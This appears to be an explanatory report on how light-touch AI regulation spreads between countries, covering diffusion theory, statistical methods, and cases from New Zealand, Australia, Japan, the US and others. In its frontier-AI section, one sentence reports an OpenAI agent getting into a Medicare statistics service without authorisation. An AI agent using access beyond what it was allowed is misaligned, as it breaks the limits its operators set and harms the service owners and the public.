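# How Permissive AI Rules Spread Between Countries

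## What permissive AI rules are and how a policy can spread

Permissive AI rules, which many writers call light-touch rules, are government policies that rely on voluntary commitments, existing law or exemptions and impose few new duties or penalties on AI developers. Binding rules, by contrast, create legal duties that an authority or court can enforce with penalties. Many governments have chosen permissive rules, and their texts often resemble one another. Political scientists have written extensively about policy diffusion, in which one government's choice changes the likelihood that another makes the same choice.

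In June 2025 Shane Reti, then New Zealand's science minister, asked the Cabinet to approve a "light touch, principle-based approach" to AI. In the Cabinet paper, the business ministry's *Going for Growth* (MBIE, 2025), he preferred existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights law to a standalone AI law. About six months later the Australian government took nearly the same position. Its *National AI Plan* (2025) builds on established, "largely technology-neutral" law, makes each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field, and offers businesses voluntary guidance based on six practices. In the plan, ministers dropped their earlier idea of mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call a "major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*.

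Australia and New Zealand may have ended up with similar policies because Australian officials copied New Zealand, or because both governments copied someone else. Either government may have feared that stricter rules would drive investment to the other, or worried about the reaction of a larger trading partner. The two countries also have similar statute books, so they may have separately decided that their existing laws were enough for the new technology. The explanation affects what to expect next, because if the choices depend on one another, a country that changes its mind can lead others to do the same, and Australia did change its mind in 2026.

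### What makes a rule permissive

A governance template is a law, guideline or policy design that other governments can copy in whole or in part. Six features mark a template as permissive, though few countries use all of them.

- The government publishes voluntary principles, and firms decide whether to follow them. New Zealand's guidance for businesses and Australia's six practices work this way. Singapore also relies on voluntary frameworks, next to rules for particular sectors, as Chee reports in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026).
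- Existing regulators apply existing law to AI. The United Kingdom does this in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).
- A law orders ministries to promote AI and asks companies to cooperate, but no authority can fine a company that declines.
- A regulatory sandbox lets firms test products under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time.
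- A liability shield protects a company from legal claims over harm connected with its product. The best-known model is the safe harbour, which frees an online platform from liability for what its users post, often on conditions.
- A national government stops its states or provinces from passing stricter rules of their own. The White House wants this in the United States, where, Chee writes, it has proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to keep state laws from hampering the technology.

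Some AI rules are more permissive than others. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a comparison of eight jurisdictions, notes that South Korea combines a policy of developing the industry with a comprehensive AI statute. AI is still subject to law under a permissive approach. When the Australian Government rejected general duties for AI developers, it had enforceable industry codes on online harm and was making non-consensual deepfakes a crime.

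In a comment that Reti included in the Cabinet paper, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner agreed that the country did not need AI-specific regulation yet, but had seen no analysis of where existing rules work well and where they leave gaps. In an international survey, four out of five New Zealanders did not think current regulation was adequate. In Britain, a government spokesperson told Business Quarter in September 2026 that nobody should assume the existing framework will always be enough.

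The usual contrast to permissive rules is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, which sorts AI systems into four risk classes. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, face no specific requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency duties, so a company has to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. From late 2027, high-risk systems, such as safety components in critical infrastructure and tools that sort job applications, must keep activity logs and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act bans the fourth class, which includes systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. It also puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to Chee, the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and authorities that member states designate enforce the Act. A company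 that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. None of the six features above gives an authority a comparable power.

### Diffusion and convergence

The standard definition of diffusion comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy. They say a policy diffuses when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions, sometimes through an international organisation or a private body. Their null hypothesis, which evidence of diffusion has to rule out, is that each government decides on its own.

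*Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) treats diffusion as a process and convergence as an outcome, a marked increase in the similarity of policies across countries. Diffusion may produce convergence, but so may governments that respond to the same problem in the same way without looking at each other. This makes it hard to tell copying from independent choice. The statistician Francis Galton raised the problem in 1889, after hearing a paper that compared marriage customs across many peoples. He asked how many of the customs were separate cases and how many were copies of one original.

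In AI policy, diffusion is hard to distinguish from independent choice because governments are answering the same question at the same time in similar words. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) examines the public lists in which governments disclose their own AI systems. It notes that similar registers may come from diffusion, but also from similar administrative problems, widely shared norms, or a limited vocabulary for describing AI. New Zealand and Australia both describe their existing law as "technology-neutral", but the phrase is so common among lawyers that its use doesn't prove anyone borrowed it.

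Governments can also draw on the same source without copying each other. New Zealand based its strategy on the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. According to MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 42 countries had agreed to these principles. Australia is also an OECD member. When two governments draw on the same OECD text, their decisions are hardly independent, so this counts as diffusion under the 2006 definition, with the OECD as the intermediary.

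Gilardi cites political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a principle, which sets a general direction, and a model, which prescribes a specific design. Models tend to spread with few changes, while principles produce looser and more varied copies. "Use existing law" is a principle. A sandbox scheme, with entry criteria and a time limit, is closer to a model, so copying should be easier to spot in sandbox schemes than in national strategies.

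In its policy, New Zealand's government committed itself to keeping its rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". This explicitly ties New Zealand's choice to choices abroad, which is diffusion by definition. The commitment works in one direction only, because New Zealand has to consider loosening its rules if the comparators loosen theirs but has no duty to follow if they tighten.

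### Four ways a policy spreads

Simmons and colleagues sort the links between governments into four mechanisms: emulation (imitation), learning, competition and coercion. Each should leave different evidence in the record, and a separate section covers the statistical tests for it.

Imitation means copying a policy because respected or similar governments have it, whatever its results. Expert networks and international bodies can define what a modern government ought to have, and officials look to countries that share their language, history or religion. Gilardi retells an extreme case from research on tax blacklists, which are government lists of foreign tax havens. Venezuelan legislators copied Mexico's law so literally that their text referred to the Mexican constitution, and because Mexico had listed Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself. Signs of imitation include borrowed wording,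 adoption among members of the same organisations, and adoption by governments that cannot carry the policy out. For example, many poor countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights without any rise in welfare spending. As a norm takes hold, the burden of proof also shifts from governments that want the policy to those that lack it. Reti's complaint that New Zealand was the only OECD country without an AI strategy fits this pattern.

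Learning means adopting a policy because evidence from elsewhere suggests that it works. For example, after Italy banned smoking in bars and restaurants with very little trouble, a leading Swiss newspaper concluded that Switzerland would find a ban easy, since Italians had a reputation for ignoring such rules. If governments are learning, adoption should follow a measurable success elsewhere, and better results should lead more countries to adopt. Officials can learn the wrong lesson, though. Latin American governments admired the jump in savings after Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, but the jump later turned out to have mainly other causes. Evidence that governments learned therefore shows that they responded to apparent results, not that the policy worked.

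Competition means adopting a policy to avoid losing investment or exports to rival countries, as governments do with company tax. Simmons and colleagues describe how a group of countries can keep strict regulation as long as none of them liberalises. Once one does and seems to gain from it, the others have a strong incentive to give up rules they would rather keep. Investors only need to believe that the lighter rules are better for business. Competition should mostly affect countries that sell similar goods or court the same investors, and have much less effect on countries that are merely open to trade. A study of investment treaties found that a coffee exporter was more likely to sign one after other coffee exporters to the same markets had signed, while signings by steel exporters elsewhere made no difference.

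*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies the competitive logic to AI, arguing that talk of an arms race between great powers drives a cycle in which each gives up regulation to stay ahead. This is a plausible account of their motives, but evidence from other policy areas calls for caution. Gilardi's review found no general race to the bottom in taxes or social protection, because domestic politics shapes how governments respond to competitive pressure. In some fields competition raised standards, as when car makers adopted California's strict emission limits to keep access to its market.

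Coercion is the mechanism in which a stronger state or an international organisation changes what a weaker government stands to gain or lose. The European Union took a similar approach when it made membership conditional on wide-ranging reforms. For AI rules, the form that matters is trade pressure, in which a stronger state uses tariffs, market access or treaty terms to change another's policy. To show coercion, Simmons and colleagues require an identifiable actor that wanted the policy, a channel through which it pushed, and adopters that depended on that actor. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to the US president, urged governments in the G20 group of large economies towards lighter AI regulation, as TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* describes. This identifies an actor and its preference, but it is lobbying unless a tariff or market-access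 term is attached. Coercion can also be hard to establish because, as Gilardi points out for international lenders, a government sometimes welcomes outside pressure as cover for an unpopular reform that it wanted anyway.

Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the four mechanisms overlap in practice. One study in their collection looked at cuts to public employment in rich countries and found a hybrid of imitation and learning. Once economists had agreed that a smaller public sector was better, governments took evidence for cuts seriously and heavily discounted evidence against them. New Zealand's papers are just as mixed. Reti told the Cabinet that a public position on AI mattered for overseas rankings and for "the need to attract foreign capital", which sounds like competition with some concern for status. The published strategy then cites research that countries with supportive frameworks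 outperform restrictive ones, which is a claim to have learned from evidence. Within a few paragraphs of each of these arguments is another, that New Zealand should act because other countries have. Stated reasons are evidence of what ministers thought would persuade, and working out which reason led to the policy requires looking at the pattern across many countries.

### Frontier AI and frontier-safety rules

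Most of the rules described so far concern ordinary uses of AI, in hiring or banking or schools. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier-safety rules govern testing, securing, reporting on or halting those models to prevent severe harm. In July 2026, for example, the Australian government turned from voluntary standards towards a mandatory framework. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* interprets this change as a decision by ministers that AI needs purpose-built regulation. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in the country, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would have to assess risks, report incidents to the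 government, secure their models during development and deployment, submit to third-party evaluation, and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these requirements. The trigger was an incident in June in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics service without authorisation.

Very few countries have a frontier AI developer. These companies are concentrated in the United States and, some way behind, China. Building a leading model takes enormous capital and data on a global scale, and MBIE gave this as the reason New Zealand should focus on using AI rather than compete with Google or OpenAI. A light rule in New Zealand therefore mostly sets what local businesses must do with models built by others, while one in the United States sets what developers must do before releasing a model. A country without a developer can still set terms for access to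 its market, as Australia plans to, but it has less influence when its market is small and the developer's home government objects.

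## How researchers separate diffusion from coincidence

Political scientists usually approach Galton's problem with event-history analysis, which estimates how likely a country is to adopt a policy in a particular year if it has not already done so. The general strategy, described in *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?* (Meseguer and Gilardi 2009), is to start with a model in which only a country's own circumstances explain its choice, then add a term for what other countries have done. If the added term helps predict adoption, researchers reject the null hypothesis that each government decided alone.

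### The event-history model

The data form a table with one row for each country in each year. A country stays in the table until it adopts the policy, and then its rows stop. For each row the researcher estimates p, the chance that country i adopts in year t:

logit(p) = a_t + b·X_i + r·W_i

The left side is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which lets the right side take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The term a_t has a separate value for each year and captures whatever affects all countries at once, such as a new technology or a financial crisis. X_i stands for the traits of country i, such as its income or the party in government, and b for how much each trait matters. W_i is the weighted share of other countries that had adopted the policy by the end of the previous year, and r measures how strongly their choices affect country i. If r is zero, the policy does not diffuse through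 the kind of link that the weights describe.

To calculate W_i, the researcher gives every other country a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If country i competes for exports with three countries, which get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then W_i is 0.5 when only the first has adopted and 0.2 when only the third has.

As an invented example of what r does, suppose a country has a 5% chance of passing an AI promotion law in a given year when none of its rivals has one. The odds are 1 to 19, and their logarithm is about −2.94. If r is 2 and the main rival, whose weight is 0.5, passes such a law, the right side rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1, to −1.94. The yearly chance is then about 12.5%. Over five years, the chance of adoption would be about 23% at the lower rate and about 49% at the higher one.

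Now suppose that governments ignore each other, so r is 0, but a new chatbot astonishes the public everywhere and adds 1 to a_t. The right side again rises from −2.94 to −1.94, and the chance again reaches 12.5%. Both cases produce the same burst of new laws, so we cannot tell from the adoption dates alone which one happened.

Researchers can separate the two explanations because W_i differs between countries in the same year. If governments follow their trade rivals, a country whose main rival has adopted has a 12.5% chance of adopting, while one whose rivals have not adopted stays at 5%. If only the chatbot matters, both countries have a 12.5% chance. With equal weights, W_i would be nearly the same for every country in a given year, and researchers could not separate r from a_t.

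The comparison needs a lot of adoptions. With 20 countries in each group, we would expect 2.5 new laws a year among those whose rival has adopted and 1 among the rest, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The comparison is also misleading when a shock hits linked countries together. If the price of coffee collapses, several coffee exporters may cut taxes within a year or two, each for domestic reasons, and the researcher will mistake this for diffusion.

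### Choosing the weights

Researchers test a mechanism by choosing weights that stand for it.

- For competition, they give more weight to a country's rivals for exports and investment. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, credit an earlier study of economic liberalisation with introducing detailed trade data for this purpose.
- For imitation, they use shared membership of international organisations, or simply the number and standing of the countries that have adopted, on the theory that each new adopter makes the policy look more proper. A candidate for AI is the Global Partnership on AI, which had 46 members in February 2026 according to the OECD. Most of them are also OECD members, though, so it would be hard to distinguish the effect of the network from the effect of being a rich country.
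- For learning, they count adopters according to their results, such as the growth rates of neighbours that have already adopted.
- For trade pressure, they can weight countries by treaty ties or by dependence on a stronger state's market. In practice, researchers have often added a marker to X_i for countries that were borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Some scholars do not count pressure as diffusion. Gilardi and Wasserfallen exclude it because a government that carries out another's orders is not reacting to what others chose. If Washington demanded the same AI rule from ten countries at once, all ten might adopt it without influencing one another, and W_i would measure the wrong thing.

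Weights also capture only the links that someone has counted. Gilardi and Wasserfallen note that policymakers misjudge and exaggerate competition, so a minister may respond to a rival that hardly appears in the trade statistics. Meseguer and Gilardi criticise most researchers for assuming that each mechanism works equally on every government and then adding the mechanisms up. As a better approach, they cite Duane Swank's study of company tax in 16 rich countries between 1981 and 1998, which found that the American tax reform of 1986 put more pressure on countries with well-established right-wing parties in government and market-led economies. If AI rules spread the same way, the same foreign example could influence Australia but not France, and an average across both would be inaccurate for each.

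### Comparing legal texts

Borrowed wording is better evidence of contact than adoption dates are. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) looked for it by comparing 1,804 AI bills, introduced in the US Congress and state legislatures between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. One model bill reportedly came from the software company Workday, and the others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council.

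The researchers split every text into sentences, ignored those shorter than ten words, and scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80% or more. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee model, nine to Workday's and four to the Council's, for a total of at most 25 bills, or under 1.5% of all those studied. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its part on data security.

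Matching text does not show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, but four of the twelve matching bills date from 2023. Some of these probably predate the model, so its drafters may have borrowed from the bills, or everyone may have used an earlier text. The choice of cut-off also affects which bills count as matches. Journalists at The Record had earlier linked six state bills to Workday's model. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of these, but a Connecticut bill fell below their threshold, and they found one in Oklahoma that the journalists had not listed.

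*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an analysis of more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025, also reports that copying between states is rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. One exception, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, is a Massachusetts bill on the most capable models that reproduces California's text, while most other states' bills on the subject add their own provisions.

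Text comparison is less reliable between countries. Korean and Japanese statutes must be translated before their wording can be compared, and the translator's habits can create or hide similarities. Stock phrases such as "technology-neutral" can also make unrelated laws look alike. A low similarity score does not prove independence either, because a government can copy a sandbox's design in its own words. The strongest evidence of borrowing is a copied mistake, such as the Venezuelan tax law's reference to Mexico's constitution, because two drafters working separately are unlikely to make the same odd error.

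### Following decisions, including decisions not to adopt

In process tracing, a researcher follows one decision through drafts, cabinet papers, minutes and interviews to find out which foreign examples officials consulted, and when. The order of events can rule out an explanation. If a ministry finished its draft before a trading partner made any demand, the demand did not cause the draft. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* argues that identifying a mechanism requires this kind of evidence, such as evidence of direct template borrowing, technical assistance or officials' own design decisions.

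Meseguer and Gilardi, who reviewed Kurt Weyland's research on pension and health reform in Latin America, report that he documented at length how international lenders circulated models and put officials in touch with foreign experience but did not dictate the reforms. A statistician who saw only that borrowers reformed might have concluded that lenders had imposed the changes. Weyland also found that expertise affected how closely countries copied. Costa Rica and Brazil, with skilled social-policy ministries, adapted the Chilean pension model to local conditions. In Bolivia and El Salvador, where finance ministry generalists led the work, officials changed less and their schemes fitted badly.

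The reviewers Meseguer and Gilardi question Weyland's claim that officials relied on mental shortcuts, for example by judging the Chilean model on a short run of early success. Some governments later turned to Latvia and Sweden for ideas and corrected the model's faults, which looks more like ordinary learning. Meseguer and Gilardi also point out that Weyland chose a policy that had spread explosively. They see the same bias in much of the field, where researchers study policies that spread because those are the ones they notice.

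The remedy is to include countries that could have adopted a rule but did not. Event-history tables do this automatically, since they have a row for every year in which a country does not adopt. Researchers doing case studies have to do it deliberately, by asking why a government with the same trade rivals, memberships and foreign advisers did not adopt the rule. Failed proposals are also useful evidence. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that richer American states have more failed AI bills and higher failure rates, so counting only the laws that passed would miss how often those states had tried.

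### Lessons from the spread of free markets

The most thorough test of the four mechanisms is a set of studies in *The Global Diffusion of Markets and Democracy* (2008) on the liberalisation of the late twentieth century. Each research team had to account for domestic causes first and then test the mechanisms against each other. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons compare the results in the book's conclusion.

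| Policy | Main explanation of its spread | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company tax cuts | Competition after the US reform of 1986 | Governments followed despite evidence that the reform did not work |
| Bilateral investment treaties | Competition between countries with similar trade partners | More signings when the evidence of a payoff was strongest |
| Opening to foreign capital | Competition, mainly among rich countries | Neighbours' growth encouraged it, and the EU required it of members |
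| Privatisation | Imitation, through American-trained economists | IMF borrowers privatised more, partly by choice |
| Cuts to public employment | Imitation of peers, with economists' approval | Governments ignored unfavourable results |
| Women's rights treaty | Imitation, through international organisations | The team did not test for learning |
| Democracy | Support and example from neighbouring countries | No sign of competition |

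Garrett and colleagues conclude that competition and imitation have strong support, while coercion and learning mattered much less. They think learning in the textbook sense is too demanding for governments, which can seldom work out what a foreign reform caused. Economists have struggled to show that privatisation made firms more profitable or countries more productive, though it seemed an obvious case of governments learning from Britain. Meseguer and Gilardi suggest that other governments may have noticed that privatisation helped Margaret Thatcher politically, which was easier to see.

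The book's contributors had trouble interpreting their results on coercion. Countries with IMF loans were more likely to privatise and to sign investment treaties, but a government that accepts an IMF programme may well have wanted to do both anyway. The editors and reviewers also disagree about the study of foreign capital. Garrett and colleagues count it as evidence for competition, while Meseguer and Gilardi see little evidence for competition in it and emphasise its finding that support for communist parties, at home and abroad, slowed liberalisation.

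Competition between governments strongly influenced policies that investors could link directly to their own returns, such as taxes, investment treaties and capital controls. Where the link was less clear, as with privatisation or a smaller civil service, governments did not noticeably compete, and expert opinion mattered more.

The financial value of most permissive AI rules is hard to calculate. An investor can work out what a lower tax rate is worth, but not what a set of voluntary principles is worth, especially if the country next door has a similar set. We should therefore expect national strategies, guidelines and statements about using existing law to spread mainly by imitation, through the OECD and the experts around it. Competition should appear where a rule changes a developer's costs by an amount it can calculate, for example a liability shield, a tax break for data centres, or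 an exemption from approval before release. Learning should be the weakest mechanism, because light AI rules are too recent for anyone to have measured much of what they do.

I put less trust in the book's finding on coercion, because most of its studies cover a period when governments were opening their economies, and they usually measured pressure by IMF loans. Loan conditions are quite different from open tariff threats, so a weak result for one is little evidence about the other. Garrett and colleagues did not expect coercion to grow, because it seemed to them out of step with a world of decentralised networks, but they allowed that it might become more prominent if the world turned towards nationalism and protection. The years since 2025 fit that description. The United States has used tariffs to bargain over other countries' digital rules, and researchers have begun to count those rules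 before and after each deal.

### Studies of AI policy up to late 2026

There seems to be no published event-history study of permissive AI rules across countries. Most of the quantitative work measures convergence rather than diffusion.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 countries and territories, found 95 national AI strategies, and coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 of them. Of these, 71 support research and 68 include ethical use of AI. The strategies differ much more on human rights, public participation, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that countries can reach such agreement independently. A strategy is also a statement of intent, so two countries can promise ethical AI in the same words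 while only one passes binding rules.

Their figures allow a rough version of the first step in an event-history study. Forty-nine countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. In both of the later periods, roughly 6 to 7% of the countries still without a strategy published one each year. If governments had been copying one another with the r of 2 from the invented example, the rate should have risen from about 6.5% to about 8%, and with no diffusion it should have stayed flat. The actual rise was between the two, and the counts are too small to show whether diffusion occurred. The countries still without a strategy in the later period may also have been less interested to begin with, which would hide a real effect.

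Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. Gilardi and Wasserfallen expect imitation to matter more among late adopters, because a policy looks more proper once many countries have adopted it. The pattern is consistent with imitation, but it could also arise because poorer countries reached the same problem later.

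The study of AI registers is one of the few with a formal test. Its team recorded which of 23 information fields each of 16 registers asks for. They scored each pair by dividing the number of fields both have by the number at least one has, so identical registers score 1. If governments were copying recent examples, registers launched close together should be more alike. Pairs launched within two years of each other scored 0.540 on average, and pairs further apart scored 0.504. When the researchers randomly shuffled the launch years among the registers many times, about 18% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so they found no evidence of convergence. With 16 registers, though, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and a government may copy an old and respected register as readily as a new one.

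Researchers have also looked for blocs of countries. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* separates how governments want to govern AI from what they want to use it for, and finds that countries mix their answers to the two questions. This weakens the idea that countries choose between an American, a European and a Chinese model. Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, study networks and clusters among the AI policies of more than 60 countries and international organisations, but the "diffusion" in their title is the spread of power to more actors, not the spread of policies. Researchers on *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School, are studying the spread of policies more directly, by examining how it is affected by the features of AI policies and of the countries that adopt them.

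Event-history models need a date for each event, and better data cannot always supply one for permissive policies. A law or a sandbox has a date, but a government can also be permissive by deciding not to legislate, or by never getting round to it. New Zealand's ministers recorded their choice in a Cabinet paper, so we can date it. Where a bill expired or nobody wrote one, there may be no decision to date. A researcher who leaves out such countries will count only the governments that announced their restraint.

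## Which countries have adopted permissive AI rules

Only governments that have made decisions on AI can be compared, and several influential permissive ones have published theirs in detail. The United Kingdom, Singapore and India issued guidance without passing a new law. Japan passed a law without penalties. In the United States, the federal government relies on presidential orders and a voluntary agreement with AI companies. These texts use similar language, but they differ in whom they address and in what a company risks by ignoring them.

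### Guidance without a new law

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles have no legal force. Ministers considered requiring regulators to take account of them, but decided to see first whether regulators would do so voluntarily. Companies remain bound by existing laws. If an AI hiring tool misuses applicants' data, for example, the Information Commissioner can still fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

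Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which tracks policy up to 15 August 2026, reports that Britain still relies on its sector regulators.

Singapore's data protection commission published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it a year later. The framework advises companies on who should be responsible for AI internally, how closely people should supervise automated decisions, how to handle data, and what to tell customers. The government added a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022, a framework for generative AI in 2024, and a framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, in January 2026. These are all voluntary, although the commission can still fine companies for misusing personal data.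 The Model Framework also shaped the AI guide that ASEAN, a group of South-East Asian countries, issued in 2024.

Singapore spends heavily on its AI industry, which it declines to regulate. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* lists S$1 billion for AI over five years, S$270 million for supercomputing and training, and S$150 million for the Enterprise Compute Initiative. Handing out money and computing power gives officials some influence over companies even when their guidance is voluntary. This is one reason a small country may find Singapore's model harder to copy than the text of its guidance.

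India's electronics ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at the current level of risk, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights already covered most harms. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines propose a governance group drawn from several ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and a safety institute to test systems, but none of these bodies could fine a company for departing from the principles. Ministries can still turn parts of the guidance into law. In February 2026 the government amended existing internet rules to require online platforms to label AI-generated content.

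### Japan's promotion law

Japan's AI statute is as permissive as a guideline. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles, most of which assign duties to the government: funding research, sharing computing facilities and data, training specialists, and writing a national AI plan. An AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all the ministers join, drafts the plan.

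Article 7 of Japan's AI Act says that any business that develops, sells or uses AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, while universities and ordinary citizens need only try to. The Act has no penalty for a company that refuses. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and then to give guidance, advice and information or "take other necessary measures". Publicity is the closest thing to a sanction. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* lists "announcement to business operators and citizens" next to guidance and advice, so officials could presumably name an offender in public. Existing criminal, privacy and copyright law still applies.

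According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, members of parliament expected the Act to cover foreign companies, although the Act doesn't mention them. Its duty to cooperate can't be enforced in Japan and would be even weaker against a developer in California.

The Act was a change of course for the Japanese government, which had signalled a preference for strong AI regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's profile of the law. When ministers presented the bill, they argued that Japan needed to promote AI because it lagged in developing and using it, and to pay some attention to risk because many citizens were worried. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* traces the aim of becoming the world's "most AI-friendly country" to a 2024 white paper, and attributes the lack of penalties to a deliberate effort to encourage investment.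 The white paper predates the American tariff campaign of 2025, so tariffs cannot have started the shift, though they may have made it harder to reverse.

### The US federal position

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 measures. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Companies must follow ordinary law, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, offers them a voluntary framework for managing risk.

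In December 2025 Trump signed an order that made a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI official US policy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), targets the states and puts no duty on developers. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list can lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies may attach conditions to other grants. The only state law the order names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against that law by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

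An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked advisers to draft legislation that would. He told them not to override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. American developers may therefore face binding rules even though federal policy is permissive.

US federal policy on frontier AI became more active in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the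 model to other trusted partners. The order says the framework must not be read as a licensing or preclearance requirement.

Officials reviewed the draft AI model evaluation framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The White House has no plans to publish it, and only companies that may take part will know the details, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (Fortune, 2026). This limits its use as a governance template, because a foreign ministry can copy the idea of voluntary review but not the text.

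In June the same administration also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this unprecedented. A company with no duty to submit a model for review may still have to withdraw it if officials object, and only participants can read the criteria in advance. American policy is therefore permissive in its written duties but much less predictable in practice.

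*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, argues that Washington has moved from a market-driven approach towards state influence over the whole AI industry, which brings it closer to China. Amazon and Microsoft are among the study's supporters. The study puts Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore in a separate group of "middle powers" that favour soft law and international harmonisation because most of the powerful companies are foreign. A different measure could produce a different classification. CERRE looks at how far a state can steer its AI industry, which a government can do through chips, contracts and export controls without putting any safety duties into law.

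### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on frontier AI at the White House. The companies' signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is fewer than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Microsoft, which is developing its own models, did not sign.

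The accord has four substantive points.

1. Each company puts "robust internal controls" in place, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI systems that hack others in unintended ways.
2. An internal team monitors whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. A committee of the board reviews the reports from both.

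No authority can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and its text has no mechanism for holding a company liable. In the European Union, by contrast, the same companies risk fines of up to 3% of global turnover if they break the rules for general-purpose models (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). However, American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, so a signatory that advertised an audit but never commissioned one might face a claim. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that nobody can simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing, but he also asked who would punish a company that failed to comply.

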